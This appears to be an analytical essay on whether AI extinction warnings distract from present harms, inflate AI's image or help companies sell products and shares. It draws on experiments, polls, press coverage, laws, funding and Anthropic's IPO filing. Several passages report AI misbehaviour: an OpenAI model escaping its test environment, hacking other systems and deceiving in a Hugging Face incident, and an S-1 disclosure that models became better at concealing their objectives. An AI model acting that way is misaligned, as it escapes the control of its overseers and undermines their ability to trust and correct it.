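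The table shows how much people who read the extinction headlines differed from the control group. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. If all 69 were false, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance, so they also calculated adjusted p-values, which are higher.

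| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
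| AI's capability of causing present harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. Six of the seven estimates are positive, although only one of those six is clearly different from zero. The negative estimate comes from Study 2, where the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold, and Study 2 alone would have given some reason to think that extinction warnings distract people from present harms.

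Study 3 did not replicate the fall. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a small fall but not with one of 0.42. The two estimates are about half a point apart, more than chance would usually produce. Perhaps British readers, who made up half of Study 2, react differently. The format may also have mattered, since people in Study 2 rated one statement about each kind of outcome and people in Study 3 rated them all. Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger and collected more ratings from each person. Still, Hoes and Gilardi describe their results better in the body of the paper, where they report no "consistent evidence" of distraction, than in the title, which says there is none. Hoes is also careful in the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future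 Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are "much more concerned" about present harms than about catastrophe. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the paper, objects that participants rated catastrophe as less likely, which doesn't mean they cared about it less. In Study 3, participants rated the impact of catastrophe about as high as that of present harms. The likelihood question also covered only the next ten years, so someone who expected a disaster in 2050 would have given it a low rating.

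The commentary quotes a response from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 essay with Seth Lazar that denied extinction was an urgent priority. "I was wrong about the distraction argument," Narayanan wrote, adding that he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out. He distinguished distraction in individuals' opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction among the coalitions that lobby for laws. He thinks the second kind has not happened either. In his view, the people worried about catastrophe and the people worried about present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

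The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly treats the Zurich result as evidence against "a simple individual-level distraction hypothesis" that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments therefore do not refute Mark Riedl's point about limited research funding and attention.

### Whether the headlines made people overrate AI

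The Zurich experiments also bear on the inflation claim, although the paper's title mentions only distraction. In Study 1, extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7 per cent of the scale's range. In Study 3, the rise was 0.25 points on the same scale. The evidence was weaker on the ten-point scale, but this is still the most consistent effect in the paper.

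Critics who say that the warnings make AI look powerful can fairly cite this result. They can also cite Study 1, where the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause *present* harms, as one would expect if the headlines had made the technology seem powerful in general. But the same increase counts against the critics' other claim, that the warnings distract from present harms. The increase was smaller in Study 3 and was not statistically significant after the adjustment, so it is weak evidence for either side.

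A higher rating of AI's capability of causing catastrophe is inflated only if the true level is lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the control group rates this capability at 2.5 out of 5 and the people who read the headlines rate it at 2.78. If the correct rating is 1, the headlines led readers further from the truth, but if it is 4, they corrected part of an underestimate. No one knows the correct rating, so the experiment can show that readers' ratings moved but not whether they moved in the wrong direction. To call the change inflation, a critic must first show that AI is less dangerous than readers think, which is what the two sides disagree about. The correct rating may also change as the technology improves, so a rating that was too high in February 2024 could be too low for the systems of late 2026.

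The wording of the capability question is also a problem, because someone could give a high rating without being impressed by the technology. They might think that AI is rather stupid and that governments will foolishly put it in charge of weapons. Study 2 included a measure that sounds closer to what the critics have in mind, the "perceived power of AI", but the paper's main text includes no result for it. Hoes and Gilardi have deposited their data and code in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so other researchers can run the comparison.

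If Michael Serazio is right that talk of deadly AI also makes it sound useful, people who read extinction headlines should rate AI as more capable of doing good as well as harm. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's benefits and plot the ratings for each group, but their text gives no estimate of the extinction headlines' effect on them. An increase in the benefit ratings would be the best evidence yet that the warnings work as advertising, while a decrease would suggest that fear puts people off AI.

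### Whether the warnings move people to act

Campaigners have tested what makes people willing to sign a petition or write to a politician. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025. The four co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to get the public engaged with AI risk. They regard extinction as a real possibility and want stricter laws to prevent it.

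The survey used maximum difference scaling to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the participant chose the most and least compelling. People who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks, and this method forces them to choose.

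Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst. The abstract calls extinction the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could drag down the average. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real did so badly that removing it raised the average to zero. Better-written messages about extinction might also have done better. But messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, though they too are about mass death, which suggests that people are not simply unwilling to think about catastrophe. They may find a bomb or a virus easier to picture than a machine that takes control.

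Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they borrowed these from other fields and have no direct evidence that they apply to AI. They had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in an earlier poll, so the result fits the strategy they were already recommending.

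A British trial reached a similar result. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology founder, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Each participant read about one harm from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act on it. Environmental harms scored highest on the resulting index at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction scored lowest at 14. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab asks donors on the funding site Manifund for $52,750 to run message experiments of this kind in Britain and the United States.

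Unlike the American message test, the British trial also measured behavior, and over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure combines participants who read about different harms, so it does not show whether reading about extinction made people more or less likely to sign. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded petition signatures, but they give no result for them in their main text.

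These results count against one version of the interest claim. If companies warn of extinction so that the public will demand regulation that shuts out their rivals, they have picked the message least likely to work. But a critic could reply that a company would rather impress the public than mobilise it. A warning that leaves people awed and passive would suit a company well, and neither test would detect the awe.

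Trippenbach and colleagues advise people worried about extinction to campaign on jobs and children. They hope that laws passed for those reasons, such as compulsory safety tests and independent audits, will later help prevent a catastrophe. If campaigners take this advice, concern about extinction would lead to more talk of present harms, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. People who have worked on those harms for years may dislike being treated as a means to an end.

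Polling suggests why a belief that AI will cause extinction might not displace other concerns. In May and June 2026, The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered American voters. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction without putting AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. That is roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the share among voters in general. The figure is approximate because of rounding, and some respondents may have been agreeing with whatever the pollster put to them. Still, it is hard to see how a belief that so few of its holders prioritise could be displacing their concerns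 about bias and fraud.

### Executives and incidents

Critics of extinction warnings are especially suspicious of those from chief executives. Hoes and Gilardi varied the topic of the headlines but not who gave the warning, so their experiments cannot show whether a warning from an executive affects people differently from one by a professor. A less formal test in the summer of 2026 came closer to showing this.

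Engagious, which NPR's *5 takeaways from a year of listening to swing voters* (2026) describes as a messaging firm, ran dial tests on AI in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a speech. Separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women heard a script in favour of safety rules. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not give the number of participants or name a client, though the script argued for specific regulations, such as government testing and a compulsory "kill switch".

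In the first round, Engagious used a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped dismissing the future dangers as fearmongering.

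The comparison is rough, because Engagious rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, and the second script acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have disarmed people. But it suggests that executives' warnings are a weak way to convince people of the danger, at least among conservatives. An event that had already happened was more persuasive than anyone's forecast. If so, critics who focus on executives' statements may be overlooking the main reason the public comes to believe the warnings.

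Engagious also tested an optimistic script against the one about safety. Participants did not believe many of the optimistic script's claims that AI would transform health, food production and the economy, and did not think of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This counts against Serazio's inference from AI being deadly to AI being useful, because people could apparently believe that AI was dangerous without believing that it would bring these benefits. The evidence is weak, since nobody compared the reactions of people who had heard a warning with those of people who had not.

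After hearing about the incident, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*, which fits the inflation claim better. If people fill in the details of a real incident from fiction, they may come to believe in abilities that the system did not have. However, the script had invited participants to think of science fiction.

### A book talk at Harvard

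Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied people who spent about an hour on the subject, rather than the minute or two it takes to read five headlines. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions at the end. Harvard's Division of Science and its library hosted the event with the Harvard Book Store. Kestin and Soares ran the survey themselves, so Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

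About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, because 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. Of the rest, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards and 6 gave a lower one.

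Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. One would expect this pattern if the arguments were new to some people and familiar to others, but also if newcomers were easier to mislead. Kestin and Soares did not ask people how much they had known until after the talk, when an hour of argument may have changed how much they thought there was to know.

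Kestin and Soares suggest that the audience gained clarity, because people whose estimates changed also tended to become more confident. But a persuasive speaker can make people more confident in something false. There was no control group, and people who have just listened to an author may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll.

The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The study shows that a long, serious argument about extinction risk can shift the opinions of people who chose to hear it. It did not measure what they thought AI could do at present, or whether they cared any less about present harms.

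### An experiment on buying and investing

None of these studies shows whether extinction warnings sell AI. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions after a single brief exposure, whereas people usually hear about AI repeatedly over several years. People's survey answers may also differ from what they do. The participants were members of the public, but much of the charge concerns how the warnings affect journalists, legislators, and the companies and investors who decide whether to buy.

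An experiment could test the sales theory directly by putting money at stake. Researchers would assign people at random to read one of five short articles:

- a company's chief executive warning that AI could cause human extinction
- a university scientist giving the same warning in the same words
- the chief executive boasting of what AI can do, with no mention of danger
- the chief executive warning about a present harm, such as fraud
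- news about an unrelated technology

The second article is meant to test whether the speaker matters. Zhang (2026), *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, provides a model for this part. In April 2026, the experiment gave 635 Chinese adults information about AI risk attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies, and measured their fear of AI and their trust in it. It did not ask them to spend anything.

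After reading, each participant would get $20 and name the most they would pay for a month's subscription to an AI assistant. A computer would then draw a price at random. Participants would buy at that price if it was no higher than the figure they named, and otherwise keep the money. This procedure rewards honesty, because someone who exaggerates may pay more than the subscription is worth to them, and someone who names too low a figure may miss a bargain. Participants could also divide a second sum between shares in AI companies, a broad stock market fund and cash, and collect its value three months later. In the meantime, the researchers could check how often buyers used their subscriptions.

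To test for inflation, the experiment would also need questions with known answers. The researchers could give a current AI system 20 everyday tasks and ask participants how many it completed. Suppose the system completed 12 and the people who read about the unrelated technology guessed 9. If those who read the extinction warning guessed 12, the warning corrected an underestimate. If they guessed 17, it inflated the technology in the sense the critics mean.

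The critics' theory predicts that readers of the executive's warning will bid and invest more than readers of the unrelated news. If they bid less, the warning hurts sales, at least to ordinary customers. They might also bid less but invest more, since someone could dislike a product and still expect it to make money. If the boast raised bids as much as the warning did, a company that wanted only to sell subscriptions would have little reason to issue the warning.

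Such an experiment would be large but not very expensive. The researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 7,850 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. A difference that small would still matter to a company with many millions of customers. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for its experiments, or about $8 each. At that rate, recruitment would cost about $65,000, and payments to participants would add to that.

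A survey experiment would leave out the investors who matter most to a frontier company. A few venture capital firms, technology companies and pension funds put in far more money than the people on a survey panel, and they can pay analysts to test the product before they invest.

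## Press attention, laws and funding since 2023

If extinction warnings distract institutions from present harms, the effect should appear in how scarce resources such as newspaper space, legislators' time and grant money are divided. Critics were still claiming in September 2026 that the warnings are a distraction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that people offered a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Marcus thinks that constant talk of the end of the world has worsened the harms AI already does. AlgorithmWatch, a European civil-society group, makes a milder version of the claim. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious, but objects that superintelligence gets "outsized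 attention" while existing models urgently need governing.

### An early test

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and co-authors, rejects the distraction argument, relying heavily on an analysis that Grunewald published in late 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, but tried to find out whether the warnings had taken anything away from the critics.

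Grunewald looked first at policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered several present harms, and between June and November members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. The bills are weak evidence, because introducing one takes a legislator very little effort.

The results for Google searches were more mixed. People searched more for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" after the spring of 2023 than in the months before, but interest in AI of every kind was growing. Grunewald therefore estimated how searches about extinction affected searches for fourteen subjects, people and organisations, after allowing for general interest in AI. For ten of them, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about extinction rose, so did searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns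 against biased software, while searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell slightly. These estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, and Grunewald admitted that something probably did.

Several critics of the warnings, including Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, also gained Twitter followers faster during or after that spring, possibly because reporters who cover a warning want somebody to disagree with it, which gives that person a chance to talk about present harms.

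Finally, Grunewald checked grants. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so its yearly support roughly quadrupled. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the 2023 statement, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. But foundations take months to arrange a grant, so Ford may have decided on both before the statement came out.

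The analysis covers only about six months after the 2023 statement, which was long enough to rule out a sudden collapse of interest in present harms but not a slower loss of money or political support.

### What newspapers covered

The earliest count of headlines seems to favour the critics, though its categories are broad. In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) sorted 671 British headlines from the first five months of 2023. They classed 37 per cent as "impending danger" and only 11 per cent as being about what AI had already got wrong or how people could misuse it. The first group includes a headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk and one about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation", while the second includes one about a chatbot that failed a French philosophy exam. The sample also ends on 30 May, the day the 2023 statement came out.

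Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after, using 5,846 articles from popular English-language news sites. Media attention to AI rose tenfold, and the coverage associated AI more closely with dangers and risks. Coverage of present harms could therefore have grown several times over even if its share of the total fell.

Neither study separates extinction from other dangers, but a small Swedish one does. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read all 74 opinion pieces about AI that they could find in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Of these, 31 focused on concrete, short-term risks and 11 on hypothetical or existential ones, while the other 32 were not mainly about risk. Attention to short-term risks also grew faster after ChatGPT appeared.

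Politicians and campaigning organisations wrote 24 of the 74 pieces, and none of those 24 was about long-term risk. A single mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the 11 that were. One of the paper's authors had co-written a piece in the sample whose title says that scare stories about AI hide the real problems, so colleagues classified it. Newspapers that print such complaints give space to present harms *because* of the warnings, which complicates the idea that the warnings and present harms compete.

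The best count covers many more countries. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to classify 16,312 articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into several categories:

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
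| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Coverage of extinction clearly did not crowd out every other AI topic. A critic who cares most about the environment could still object, with some justification, that existential risk got nearly four times as much coverage as AI's use of energy, water and minerals. But newspapers gave far more space to jobs and deception than to either topic, so extinction is not the obvious reason the environment got less attention.

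These figures are rough. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, mostly because of paywalls. When they compared the model's labels with their own, they judged about 15 per cent to be plainly wrong. They also give only one figure for the whole period, which doesn't show whether coverage of present harms dipped in June 2023.

In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted articles from six countries by a different scheme. They found that 20 per cent of American articles on AI's harms dealt with the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, about as many as dealt with discrimination and toxic content. In the safety category, left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about chatbots whose safeguards break easily, and right-leaning outlets about machines that might wipe out humanity.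 Right-leaning outlets gave discrimination the largest share, but some of their stories were about chatbots biased against conservatives. More coverage of "discrimination" therefore does not always mean more coverage of the kind the critics have in mind.

More recent evidence supports this. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American daily newspapers, found that they emphasised AI's everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, looked at 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 for CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for corporate clients. Loss of human oversight had been the leading risk in 2025, but in 2026 attention moved to cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Of the 16 storylines Sanchis tracked, the top four included the "AI arms race" but not "AI as an existential threat".

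Chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in that coverage and produced its most positive stories. If they were using the press to spread fear of their products, they still mostly talked about other things. The coverage predates the resignation of September 2026, which may have changed this pattern.

Figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, offer critics some support. According to its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, media coverage of AI incidents has grown but fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share may only mean that news about products and investment grew faster. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the incidents into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share of coverage while others are losing it, so present harms also compete with one another for coverage.

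Perhaps coverage of present harms should have grown faster still, because the harms were multiplying. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database increased by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. By that measure, the press would have needed to publish more than twice as many stories about present harms in 2024 as in 2022 to keep up. But the database is a collection of media reports, so it cannot be used to count the harms the press missed.

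### What the public noticed

The public took up the idea that AI could cause human extinction more slowly than the headlines of 2023 might suggest. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that wants more people to know about the danger, has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counted how many mention AI, robots or computers unprompted. The share was 7 per cent in the first survey, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in the latest survey, in 2026.

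The 2023 statement came out between the second and third surveys, when the share rose by only three points. With about 300 people in each survey, a rise that small could easily be chance. The ten-point rise during 2026 is probably real, and the Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue AI systems caused it. The Observatory recruits through Prolific, so its participants are not a cross-section of the country, and it admits that some of them do not take the question seriously.

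Worries about present harms persisted as awareness of extinction warnings grew. Sanchis surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries in 2026 and found that cybercrime, misinformation and lost jobs were major reasons for distrusting AI. People can hold both worries at once, as the Zurich experiments found, but legislators may be less able to act on both.

### What legislators passed

Comparing what some of the main laws require and how they punish violations is more useful than counting them. A count would be misleading because a short statute on deepfakes and the European Union's entire AI Act would each count as one law.

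| Law | Main concern | Strongest penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024), list of banned uses | Present harms, such as manipulation and social scoring | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act (2024), rules for general-purpose models | Several, including catastrophic risks from the most capable models | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
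| US Take It Down Act (2025) | Intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes | Prison, and a duty on platforms to remove images within 48 hours |
| California's companion chatbot law (2025) | Suicide, self-harm and the safety of children | Injured users can sue |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Catastrophic risks | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

The laws on present harms are at least as strict as those on catastrophe. California's frontier law mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and does not stop them from building anything. People who violate the Take It Down Act, a law on present harms, can go to prison.

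The EU's AI Act allows a rough comparison of a law before and after the extinction warnings. The European Commission published its draft in April 2021, and the European Parliament approved the final text in March 2024. In between, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, but also a ban on software that reads people's emotions in schools and workplaces. Parliament's committees had backed the ban a few weeks before the 2023 statement, so the statement did not prompt it. The ban then stayed in the bill through the months when talk of extinction was most prominent.

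California's record is similar. In 2025, a year after vetoing the bill on catastrophic risk, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the frontier law and the chatbot law about two weeks apart. One would expect this if legislators can deal with both subjects, or if different legislators take an interest in each.

When AI rules were blocked or withdrawn, the reason was usually something other than extinction. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Newsom worried that the vetoed bill would burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation in a competitive global market. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, which covered both present harms and catastrophic risks, to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Fear of losing a race to other companies or countries, which AI companies have encouraged in their lobbying, seems a bigger obstacle to laws on present harms than fear of extinction.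 Critics could reply that extinction talk feeds the race by making AI sound so powerful, but that is a different argument from the one about attention.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

The critics' strongest example is the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered misuse of the most advanced AI, unpredictable leaps in its abilities and loss of control over it. The fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality together. A newspaper's website can always add another article, but ministers at a two-day summit have limited time, so discussing loss of control leaves them less time for problems such as wrongful arrests.

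The organisers had said beforehand that they were not dismissing misinformation, bias or job losses, but thought existing international processes and national laws could handle these better. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice, arguing that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as climate summits deal with global warming rather than air pollution or habitat loss.

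This defence is only partly convincing. Governments hold separate United Nations conferences on biodiversity, so people who care about habitats have another forum. Deepfakes and online fraud cross borders as easily as a dangerous model does. On the other hand, a broader meeting might have achieved less on every subject, and nobody knows whether the ministers would have agreed to anything useful about bias if they had spent all day on it.

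Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics can reasonably see this as the kind of narrowing they had warned about, but the institute's priorities moved to other present harms. In the same announcement, the government created a team to study criminal uses of AI, such as making images of child sexual abuse.

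### Who pays for the research

On the first day of the summit, ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms and related public-interest projects. In October 2025 a coalition of ten foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a pledge of $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, education, labour, culture and security. For comparison, Open Philanthropy, long the largest charitable funder of research on catastrophic risk from AI, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025.

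These figures make it hard to argue that the foundations abandoned present harms, but do not show which field is better funded. One is a five-year pledge by ten donors and the other a single call for proposals by one donor, and AI companies also pay for a great deal of safety research themselves.

The two fields also have largely different funders. Ford and MacArthur have mostly supported work on rights and inequality, while Open Philanthropy built its AI programme around catastrophic risk. The money Open Philanthropy gave to safety research therefore probably would not have gone to the Algorithmic Justice League otherwise. Mark Riedl's worry about limited research funding applies better to governments and universities, where both kinds of researcher may compete for the same budget or professorship. A university's decision to hire a specialist in catastrophic risk instead of one in discrimination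 could affect a field for thirty years without showing up in grant data.

### A comparison that could reveal distraction

Most of this evidence shows attention to both kinds of risk growing together. That counts against the strongest version of the distraction claim, that present harms would stop getting attention. It does not refute the weaker version, because present harms might have received even more attention without the warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature passed four laws on present harms in 2022 and ten in 2024. If it would have passed fourteen in 2024 had nobody mentioned extinction, the warnings prevented four laws even though the number passed more than doubled.

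To estimate the missing four, researchers need a sudden burst of warnings that did not coincide with other AI news. The open letter of March 2023 is a poor choice because OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier, which might explain any change in coverage. The 2023 statement would be better, and Jacob Coxon's resignation might be too, if researchers can separate it from the incidents of the preceding summer.

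Researchers could count each newspaper's stories about wrongful arrests, deepfakes and biased software in the six weeks before and after the burst. They would also need to count stories on a comparable subject that has little to do with AI, such as ordinary data breaches, in case a war or an election had reduced coverage of all technology. Front pages and opinion pages would be the most informative, because an editor who prints one piece there has to leave out another.

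A similar comparison would work for legislatures. Researchers could identify members who began working on catastrophic risk after a burst of warnings, match them with colleagues who had sponsored similar bills before, and see whether the first group then did less about deepfakes or discrimination. Hours of committee hearings would be a better measure than bills because committee time is limited. If stories and hearings about present harms fell below their usual level after several separate bursts, and extinction took their place, the critics would have the evidence they have lacked so far. A rise would suggest that Bender and the other critics, though right about many of the harms, are wrong that the warnings draw attention away from them.

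## How investors respond to talk of extinction

Part of the interest claim is that extinction warnings bring in capital. To support this, evidence must show that investors pay more after a warning than they would have paid without it, not just that they keep buying. If an investor would have paid $80 for a share without the warning and still pays $80 after hearing it, the warning attracted no extra capital.

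### What investors told Axios

The most direct testimony that investors are indifferent to talk of extinction comes from Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, published in September 2026, the same week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when Axios asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said investors were focused on how much revenue the companies could earn, given how fast those companies had grown.

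Axios itself goes further, arguing that if AI is powerful enough to threaten everyone, companies and governments will have to buy it to defend themselves, and spending that used to be optional will become compulsory. This would explain how a warning could make money, but Axios does not attribute the argument to any investor. The argument is also stronger for hacking than for extinction, so a company that wanted to frighten customers into spending would do better to warn about hacking. A bank whose attackers use AI to find flaws in its software has a good reason to buy AI that finds them first. But no bank can buy protection against extinction, and if the warnings are right, buying more AI might bring it closer.

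Singh came closest to endorsing the interest claim. Companies go on a "roadshow" to meet investors before an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public. Singh said of the attention the warnings were getting, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". But Anthropic already had plenty of attention. Three months earlier, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had observed that Wall Street knew the stories of Anthropic and OpenAI very well.

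The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios in September that investors were "all over the map". Some feared the doom talk would backfire by leading the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting everyone else's. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried less about the end of humanity than about an ordinary failure, like the faulty update that cost the software company CrowdStrike much of its market value. None of the four said a warning had made anyone pay more for shares.

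### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when the September warnings came, which made the timing look convenient. The warnings could have affected the price of Anthropic's shares, but they cannot explain its decision to list, because it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration documents at the start of June.

Within days of the resignation, Sam Altman ruled out an OpenAI IPO in 2026, as Ma (2026) reports in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. Altman said there was a lot to do on safety and alignment and called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. If talk of extinction were the best advertisement for a share sale, this would have been an ideal time to go ahead with one. Altman may have had other, unstated reasons for waiting, and OpenAI could still raise money privately.

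Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. US law requires companies to tell prospective shareholders about the risks of investing, and Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls these the wildest risk factors in IPO history. The risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

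The length is weak evidence of a sales pitch. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have good reason to include too much. Many of the pages also concern other matters, such as computing contracts and a dispute with the Pentagon. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, had nearly the opposite impression from Mills. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger "quite a lot" and tries to sound like a normal company. If Anthropic's executives thought that talk of extinction sells shares, they would probably dwell on it in the document they wrote for buyers.

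A letter from the founders in the same filing fits the critics' theory better. "To build AI is to harness cognition itself," they write (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*), and they add that people can use anything so powerful for ill as well as good. The founders present danger as a result of power, much as Michael Serazio says the warnings do, but that sentence is about misuse rather than extinction.

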